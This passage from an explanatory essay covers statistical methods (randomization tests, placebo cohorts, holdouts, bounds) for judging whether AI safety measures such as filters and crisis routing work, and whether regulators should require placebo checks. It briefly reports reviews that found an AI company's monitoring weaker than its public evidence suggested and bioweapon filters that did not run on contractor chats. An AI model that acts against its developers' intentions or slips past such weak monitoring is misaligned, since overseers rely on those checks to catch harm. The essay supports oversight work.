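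Another way to deal with changing effects is to test each event time separately (*Fit CATE Once*, 2026). In month 5, region A is at event time 2, region B has just adopted, and C and D don't have the filter. If nobody anticipates the filter and it has no effect at event time 2, the lottery was equally likely to put any of A, C and D in A's place. The evaluator can then check how unusual A's rate is among the three. With only three regions, the p-value can't be below 0.33, so following a changing effect this way takes many more regions.

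### Why more start dates help more than more data

A company can't make up for a narrow choice of start dates by collecting data for longer. In a simulation, Chen kept the number of possible start dates at 40 and lengthened the series from 80 periods to 640, but the test became no better at detecting the effect.

The p-value stays high because start dates just before or after the real one give almost the same statistic. Allowing a wider range of start dates lowers it by adding orders that are far from the real one and give less extreme statistics. A longer series with the same range of start dates adds no new orders.

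Chen estimated how many possible start dates each unit needs for a rank-based test to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of one standard deviation of the period-to-period noise.

| Units | Possible start dates per unit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 |
| 2 | 50 |
| 3 | 30 |
| 4 | 20 |

With weekly data, four regions would need 20 possible start weeks each, plus a few weeks at either end. These figures assume that noise is independent from week to week. If neighbouring weeks had a correlation of 0.5, the range of possible start dates would have to be about 2.5 to 3.3 times as wide, so the last possible start would come about a year after the first. An effect half as large would require roughly four to five times as many possible dates. Chen's results cover only rollouts in which every unit eventually adopts, so they don't show how much a region like D would help.

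### When nobody drew lots

When laws or business decisions set the order of adoption, an evaluator can still list the possible orders, but some were much more likely than others. In *Randomization Tests in Observational Studies with Staggered Adoption of Treatment*, Shaikh and Toulis (2021) use a Cox model to estimate how likely each order was. The model relates each unit's characteristics to the time until an event, in this case adoption.

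If x is a region's characteristic, such as its share of teenage users, and β measures how strongly that characteristic speeds up adoption, then

chance that region i adopts first = exp(βxᵢ) / sum of exp(βxₖ) over all regions k.

The evaluator estimates β from all the adoption dates, then calculates the statistic as if each region in turn had been the first adopter. To get the p-value, the evaluator takes every region whose statistic is at least as large as the real first adopter's and adds up their probabilities of adopting first. Suppose there are four regions, and region A adopted first and had the largest fall in harm. The p-value is 0.25 if all four were equally likely to adopt first, and 0.40 if A had a 40% chance of doing so.

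Ignoring units' unequal chances of adopting first can produce too many false positives. In Shaikh and Toulis's simulations, a characteristic affected both the outcome and the adoption date. A test that treated all units as equally likely to go first gave false positives 14 to 21% of the time instead of 5%. The false positive rate of their own test stayed close to 5% when the Cox model was correct, but reached 18% in some simulations where it wasn't.

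The method has three main conditions:

- Among regions with the same measured characteristics, the adoption date must be unrelated to what harm would have been without the measure. This fails if regions adopt because of a spike in harm that those characteristics don't capture.
- No two regions may adopt at the same moment. Laws often take effect on shared dates such as 1 January.
- There must be enough regions to estimate β well. The simulations used 25 to 100, more than the twelve American states with companion laws.

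Shaikh and Toulis also reanalysed California's tobacco-control programme. California's result stood out more than that of any of the 38 other states, so if every state had been equally likely to go first, the p-value would be 1/39, or 0.026. Under their model, California had a 4.4% chance of going first, compared with only 0.13% for Kentucky, a tobacco-growing state. Using these unequal chances raises the p-value to 0.044. They tried more than 30,000 versions of the analysis, and the p-value was below 0.10 in all of them and below 0.05 in the vast majority.

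#### Large regions that adopt together

Hagemann's placebo test suits regions that adopt on the same date, where the Cox model doesn't apply. The evaluator reduces each region's data to one number, such as its change in harm after that date, and compares the average for the adopters with the average for the other regions. The evaluator then repeats the comparison for every way of labelling the same number of regions as adopters. With three adopters and three other regions, there are 20 possible labellings, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.05.

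This test relies on assumptions about the data instead of a lottery. Each region must have many observations, the number must be roughly similar across regions, and shocks within a region must fade rather than accumulate. The regions must also be independent, and they are not if a surge in attacks hits only regions that share a language.

Some regions may also be much noisier than others, which can make a chance result look extreme. With four adopters and four other regions there are 70 labellings, so a result that ranks first has an apparent p-value of 1/70, or 0.014. But Hagemann (2019), in *Permutation inference with a finite number of heterogeneous clusters*, calculated that if the regions' noise differs enough, a measure with no effect might rank first up to 9% of the time.

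Hagemann's adjusted test allows for this by requiring a smaller p-value. With five regions in each group, the ordinary p-value must be at most 0.0158 for the result to be significant at the 5% level. A one-sided test needs at least four regions in each group at the 10% level and five at the 5% level. Both of Hagemann's tests still assume that the two groups would have had the same expected change without the measure, so they don't correct for non-parallel trends.

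### Are model versions interchangeable?

An evaluator who shuffles model versions in the same way can mistake a steady trend for an effect of a safety measure. Suppose a company releases six versions with harm rates of 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 per 10,000, and adds a new kind of safety training to the last three. The first three average 9 and the last three average 6. There are 20 ways to choose three versions out of six, and the real choice gives the largest fall, so the p-value is 0.05. But harm was already falling by 1 with each release, so the safety training may have done nothing. Any steady improvement across the six versions would give the same p-value.

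The shuffle is valid only if the versions are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their names wouldn't change the probability of any set of outcomes without the measure. *Unit-Level Conformal Inference for Panel Counterfactuals* (2026) similarly requires, for staggered rollouts, that the histories adopters and never-treated units would have without the measure be exchangeable given the adoption dates. *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (2026) notes that exchangeability fails when the treated unit is unlike the units in the comparison. Successive versions differ because developers try to make each one better than the last. Their order also wasn't random, since the sixth version builds on what the company learned from the first five.

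Changes between releases are a more plausible candidate. In the example, every release lowers harm by 1, so the release that introduced the safety training doesn't stand out and the p-value is 1, which is correct if the training did nothing.

Comparing a release with earlier ones works only if the size and variability of the changes are stable over time. Alvarez and colleagues point out that methods which borrow information from other periods need this stability, and usually many untreated periods. A company would need at least 19 earlier changes to reach a p-value of 0.05. Minor updates and new generations of models probably don't vary by similar amounts, so the company could not just pool them. Neighbouring changes also share a version, so if one version scores badly by chance, harm appears to rise at its release and fall at the next. Even if a release did stand out, the evaluator would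 still have to separate the effect of the safety training from that of everything else new in that version.

Successive versions therefore can't be treated as interchangeable, and the changes from one version to the next can be only under assumptions that are hard to defend for AI. But a company can get a valid test by randomising something other than the order of development.

- If four versions are in service at once, it can add an external filter to them on four dates in random order, which gives 24 orders. The versions don't have to be alike, because, as Zhang and Zhao stress, a randomization test relies on the lottery and not on exchangeability.
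- It can train eight copies of a small model that differ only in their random starting values, and draw lots to choose four for the safety training. That gives 70 possible choices and a smallest p-value of 0.014. The result might not carry over to a much larger model.

### Reporting a p-value or a rank

The same calculation can support different conclusions depending on how the company chose the rollout order, so an evaluator's report needs to describe how that was done. If the company drew lots, the p-value limits how often a useless measure would pass the test. Otherwise, the calculation gives that guarantee only under further assumptions about the units or how they came to adopt the measure. Zhang and Zhao call a test without random assignment a "quasi-randomization test".

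After a lottery, the report could say:

> The company drew lots among four regions to give three of them different start dates and leave the fourth without the filter. Of the 24 possible assignments, only the actual one gives a fall in harm this large (p = 0.042, one-sided).

Without a lottery, a rank is more accurate:

> Harm fell more in Region A than in the other three regions. The company chose A to go first because its safety team was based there, so we report the ranking without a p-value.

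An evaluator with more regions can also report how unequal the regions' chances of adopting first would have to be to change the conclusion. When the first adopter ranks first, its p-value in Shaikh and Toulis's method is its chance of having adopted first. For California, that chance would be 2.6% if all 39 states had been equally likely to adopt first. The p-value stays below 0.05 as long as California was less than about twice as likely to adopt first as the average state.

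## Whether placebo cohorts should be required

Without random assignment, a placebo cohort is often the best check an evaluator has. A regulator, a journal or a company's own safety board might therefore refuse to believe any claim without one. Whether they should depends on what people will do with the claim.

### Releasing a measure, claiming it worked and relying on it

Suppose engineers think a new filter has a 50% chance of working in real use, and that if it works it will remove 2 harmful replies per 10,000 conversations. At 100 million conversations a month, releasing it would prevent 10,000 harmful replies a month on average. Waiting three months for better evidence would therefore allow about 30,000 more harmful replies, while the company can withdraw a released filter if it blocks too many harmless requests. Making release wait for a placebo cohort would probably do more harm than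 good.

Announcing that the filter worked, however, protects nobody by itself, and if the announcement is wrong, other companies may copy a useless filter and regulators may stop asking for a better one. A few weeks of checking first is a small burden compared with those risks.

A company should need the strongest evidence when it uses the claim to relax another safeguard. Suppose human reviewers prevent 3 harmful replies per 10,000, and the company wants to replace them with the filter. If the filter does nothing, harmful replies will rise by 3 per 10,000, and the company may not notice for months, especially if the reviewers were also the ones counting harmful replies.

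A low rate of harm does not by itself justify this kind of reliance, because it may have other causes than the safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate claims about what its models can do, whether they are misaligned (inclined to act against their developers' intentions) and whether safeguards would stop the resulting harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training.

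Suppose a model with safeguards causes one serious incident per million tasks. Without them, it might still cause only one, or it might cause 100, in which case the safeguards stop 99. The incident record is the same either way. The difference matters if the company then builds a stronger model that would cause 100 incidents per million tasks without safeguards. The company should expect one incident per million tasks if the safeguards stop 99% of them, and 100 if they stop none.

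A placebo cohort can't show whether safeguards prevent catastrophes, because neither the real nor the placebo group will have had one. The company has to attack its own safeguards instead, or test models with and without them.

### What trial standards and laws already ask for

The closest published standards for AI are Kelly and colleagues' 33 guidelines for randomised trials of how access to AI changes people's performance. The guidelines require sensitivity analyses, and a placebo cohort could serve as one.

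They also argue that researchers should make strong causal claims only when others can verify them. At the lowest of their four levels, researchers disclose whether they followed each practice, such as registering a plan in advance. At the second, they share the materials. At the third, an independent party confirms that the code runs and that the plan is dated before data collection. At the highest, others repeat the work with the same data, a different analysis or new data. Under this scheme, readers should trust a successful placebo test much less if the company only mentions it than if an outsider has rerun it.

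Medicine has long had checklists for what researchers should put in a trial's plan (SPIRIT) and what they should report (CONSORT), and both have versions for AI. American drug regulations go further and require a controlled comparison, but let the researcher choose the kind. The comparison group can receive a placebo, a different dose, no treatment or an established treatment. Researchers can also compare against historical records, though normally only in special circumstances, such as when a disease has a high and predictable death rate.

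(A placebo pill does a different job from a placebo cohort. The pill keeps patients' expectations equal in both groups, while the cohort tests the evaluator's method on units that received nothing.)

Mostly by convention, economists expect difference-in-differences studies to show trends from before adoption. This convention has not worked especially well because, as Roth found, the usual tests often have too little power to detect trends that would meaningfully bias the result. Similarly, epidemiologists often use negative controls without explaining why those controls should share the main result's biases. A placebo-cohort requirement for studies of AI safety measures could easily become the same kind of formality.

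Recent AI laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, release a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, and neither law requires a comparison group. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for rigorous model evaluations, but not for comparisons between users who have a safeguard and users who lack it.

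California's separate 2025 law on companion chatbots comes closer to collecting outcome data. As passed, it requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred a user to a crisis service. That number could rise because detection improved, the product gained users, or more of them were in distress. The count doesn't measure whether the referrals helped. Reporting duties can also create a period effect, since companies may look harder for incidents once they have to report them.

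Any rule requiring placebo cohorts would need companies to make claims precise enough to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the debate about auditing AI companies is premature, because the companies don't make "structured, standardized claims about risk and safety" that outsiders could verify or falsify. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which researchers have no settled way to measure. Everyday harms are easier to measure. A company could say that its filter cut harmful replies from 10 to 8 per 10,000 conversations in three named regions between March and June, relative to two regions without it. An outsider could tell from that claim alone which regions and dates might serve as placebos.

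### Arguments for three different rules

The possible rules below draw on practice in medicine and economics, not on a published proposal for AI.

The strictest rule would require a placebo cohort in every evaluation of a staggered rollout, whether or not the company randomized the rollout. This would often take little extra work, because regions that adopted late have data from before the measure, and the evaluator can rerun the planned analysis on those data with a false adoption date. A rule without exceptions also leaves companies no room to argue that their own case is special. Even a randomized rollout can go wrong if an engineer switches on the measure for the wrong accounts or a logging fault loses records from one group. Once thirty studies had published their placebo results, readers of the next study would also have some idea how large the estimated effect usually is when the true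 effect is zero.

A universal requirement would be a problem for rollouts that have no good placebo. For example, a company that has never re-released an unchanged model has nothing to compare with a real update. It would have to use a bad placebo or keep its evaluation to itself, and neither helps the public.

A narrower rule would require placebo cohorts only for claims about real-world effects in non-randomised rollouts. Placebo cohorts are mainly used to detect trends that differ between groups, and randomisation already makes those trends equal on average. Exempting randomised rollouts would also give companies a reason to randomise. The rule would not cover claims about fixed tests, because calendar trends can't affect a comparison between two models that answer the same prompts on the same day.

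Companies might respond by making their claims vaguer. "Safer responses" could describe a test score or a change in live conversations, so the rule should treat ambiguous claims as claims about live use. It should also require proof of the lottery, such as a method published before the draw.

Others would drop the placebo requirement and ask for a random holdout or, failing that, bounds on the bias. A placebo cohort can only help detect bias, whereas a random holdout removes its main source. Bounds show how much bias would overturn the result. This position is the best statistically but the hardest to carry out. Holdouts leave some people without protection, and evaluators who report bounds still have to justify their width. Placebo estimates are one of the better ways to do that, so evaluators who reject the requirement may still run placebos.

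### How much a pass is worth

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 studies, half are biased, and a placebo check wrongly fails 5% of the sound ones. If the check fails 30% of the biased studies, 350 biased studies and 475 sound ones pass, so a pass lowers the chance of bias only from 50% to 42%. If the check fails 90% of the biased studies, only 50 of them pass, and a pass lowers the chance of bias to about 10%.

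In general,

chance of bias after a pass = b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

where b is the share of studies that are biased, c the share of those that the check catches, and f the share of sound studies that it wrongly fails. The next table keeps f at 5%.

| Biased before the check | After a pass, if the check catches 30% | After a pass, if it catches 90% | After a fail, if it catches 30% |
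|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 1% | 24% |
| 20% | 16% | 3% | 60% |
| 50% | 42% | 10% | 86% |
| 80% | 75% | 30% | 96% |

The last column strongly supports making companies publish placebo results. If half of studies are biased, a study that fails even the weak check has an 86% chance of being biased, while passing it barely lowers the chance below 50%. Requiring companies to publish the result, whatever it is, would therefore be more useful than requiring them to pass.

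The top row could describe well-run lotteries, in which bias is rare. About three quarters of the failed placebos in that row would be false alarms. This supports exempting randomised rollouts from the requirement, or at least not discarding their results after one failed placebo.

An evaluator can estimate how likely a placebo test is to detect a bias before running the test. Suppose a company claims that a filter removed 3 harmful replies per 10,000, so a bias of 3 per 10,000 could account for the whole claim. If the placebo estimate would share this bias in full and has a standard error of 2, a test at the 5% level will detect the bias about 32% of the time. With a standard error of 1, it will detect the bias about 85% of the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as much data if the errors are independent, or more regions if most of the noise is specific to each region.

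Requiring several placebo cohorts would cause more sound studies to fail. If each check wrongly fails 5% of sound studies, five independent checks would fail 23% of them. Passing all five would be stronger evidence than passing one. If each check catches 30% of biased studies, passing all five would lower the chance of bias from 50% to 18%. But five placebos from the same rollout usually share a grader and often a comparison region, so in the worst case the five checks are equivalent to one.

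A published pass is even weaker evidence if a company runs five placebos and publishes only one that passed. Suppose each check is independent and catches 90% of biased studies. At least one of the five will still pass in 41% of biased studies and in nearly all sound ones. If half of all studies are biased to begin with, the chance of bias after such a pass is 29%, compared with 10% when only one placebo is run. With the weaker check, 99.8% of biased studies can produce at least one pass, so a published pass is almost no evidence that a study is sound.

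A plan whose date an outsider can confirm would prevent most of this, provided it names every placebo and the company reports them all. The company could still choose placebos it expected to pass, so a regulator or outside evaluator could choose some of the false dates, under a rule that matches how the real dates came about.

If we assume, for simplicity, that the filter does nothing when the study is biased, then replacing the company's reviewers after the study passes the weak check would add an average of 1.3 harmful replies per 10,000, compared with 0.3 after it passes the strong one. A careful company would first remove the reviewers from a small random share of conversations and see whether harm rose there.

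### The people who go without the measure

Placebo cohorts have an ethical advantage when they consist of regions already waiting for the measure, because analysing their records does not delay the rollout. The advantage disappears if the company keeps a region waiting just to have a placebo.

Keeping a holdout means deliberately withholding protection from some users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly active users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a holdout of a million weekly active users would include about 1,500 such people each week. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods develop.

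Only some of those 1,500 people would be worse off. Suppose the chatbot responds badly to 10% of them without a new safeguard and 5% with it. The holdout would then expose 75 more people a week to a bad response. Even that would be hard to defend for longer than the evaluation needs.

The evaluation may take less time than a company would assume. With two equal groups, the sample-size formula from the section on design gives about 430 at-risk users per group to detect a fall in bad responses from 10% to 5%. At OpenAI's rate of at-risk users, each group would need about 290,000 users for one week, and about 22 extra people would receive a bad response. The company would have to hold out more people to measure a safeguard that helps less. Detecting a fall from 10% to 8% would take about 3,200 at-risk users per group, or about 2.1 million users in each group for one week, with about 64 extra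 bad responses. These figures assume that the company can reliably find the at-risk users, which OpenAI says is difficult.

Medical researchers usually justify a randomised trial by uncertainty about which treatment is better. Some AI safeguards meet that condition. Crisis routing might get people help sooner, or it might teach them to hide their distress from the chatbot. It is much harder to justify withholding a measure that the company already has good reason to think prevents deaths.

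The company can often avoid withholding protection. It can compare two versions of the safeguard, so everyone has one, or randomise the order of a rollout that has to be gradual anyway. If it does use a holdout, it could exclude accounts that probably belong to children, although the result would then not apply to them. In any case, people outside the product team should review the plan first, since most users won't know they are in an experiment.

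#### Stopping early

Someone independent also needs the power to end a holdout early. The plan should set the rules for stopping, because repeated looks at the data make false positives more likely. If an evaluator tests a useless measure at the 5% level on five evenly spaced occasions, the chance of at least one significant result is about 14%. Pocock's method, a common correction, requires a p-value below about 0.016 at each of the five looks. An ethics board may want a less demanding threshold for stopping because of harm, since stopping on a false alarm loses only some information.

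If a company ends a staggered rollout early because the measure works, it gives the measure to all the waiting regions at once. This is right for the users if the evidence is strong, but it ends the comparison, and trials stopped when the results are striking tend to exaggerate the effect. The company should therefore be slow to relax its other safeguards.

### Results about models that have been replaced

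Any requirement takes time to meet, and AI research already lags well behind the models it studies. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models. The median age of the newest model in each was 474 days at publication, rising to 531 days for publications from 2026. Among publications from 2026 whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after the successor's release.

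Peer review accounts for only part of the delay. For journal articles with usable records, the model's median age was 299 days when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took a median of 137 more days. For preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review, the median age was 218 days. Since OpenAI generally removes an old model from ChatGPT 90 days after releasing its successor, a rule enforced only by journals would often come too late to protect anyone from a false claim about the model they were using.

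Gabashvili notes that a successor model doesn't invalidate earlier findings. A study of a filter or crisis routing may also remain useful for longer than a study of a model, because the same safeguard can stay in place across several model versions.

Randomised trials can be slow too. In an essay on an eight-week trial with 153 novices in a biology laboratory, METR reports that developers launched four frontier models while it ran. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, though METR blames a shortage of skilled staff more than the cost. METR proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year, alongside faster tests of each release. The proposal applies only where a company can tighten safeguards later if a trial shows the need, which it can't do once it has let the public download the model.

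A placebo requirement could let a company announce an early estimate, as long as it labels the estimate preliminary and gives a date for the placebo results. Most placebo cohorts use data the company already has, so checking them should take days or weeks. The company could keep the new filter running in the meantime, but it shouldn't dismiss its reviewers yet.

### Access for outside evaluators

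A company that runs its own placebo checks also controls the launch records, the harm counts and the decision to publish. Outsiders often see little of this. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts about trials of AI's effect on human performance and interviewed 16, only one of whom worked at an AI company. Three of the 16 studies discussed were unlikely to be made public, for commercial or security reasons.

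METR's October review of Anthropic shows what access to internal documents can add. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Examples missing from the public version of the report led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and set conditions for evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

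According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take a good deal on trust. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A placebo rule should give reviewers a similar right. Otherwise a company could remove a failed placebo from a review without readers knowing.

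Placebo checks should need less secrecy than a full risk assessment. The evaluator needs monthly counts of harm and conversations, changes to the grader, the dates of other safeguards, and a record of when the measure actually ran, not just its official launch date. Anthropic first deployed models with filters to stop them from helping to build biological weapons in May 2025, but the filters did not run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An evaluator working from the launch date would have counted those conversations as protected. They form an accidental untreated group, but a poor one for measuring the filters' benefit, because contractors' requests at work probably differ from the public's.

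### When each rule makes most sense

A universal requirement makes most sense if companies must publish their placebo results but face no penalty for a failure they explain. It suits companies that stage many rollouts and keep good records, because an extra placebo takes them little work and their results would show how large each method's errors can be. Rollouts with no valid placebo should be exempt. If a placebo fails in a randomised rollout, the evaluator should check the assignment and the logs before doubting the estimate.

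The narrower rule is the best default for public claims. The case for it is strongest when a law or business decision set the order of adoption, when harm is common enough for the placebo check to detect most serious biases, and when some regions have yet to adopt the measure. If the check has only a 30% chance of detecting a bias as large as the claimed effect, the company should publish that figure beside the result and make a weaker claim.

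Asking for holdouts or bounds instead makes most sense when a company wants to relax another safeguard, because it then needs to know how much harm the new measure prevents. A holdout is better if experts really disagree about whether the measure helps and a short trial could settle the question. Bounds are better when everyone already has the measure or when withholding it would be wrong. If even the most favourable defensible bound allows for the possibility that the measure has no benefit, the company should keep the old safeguard.
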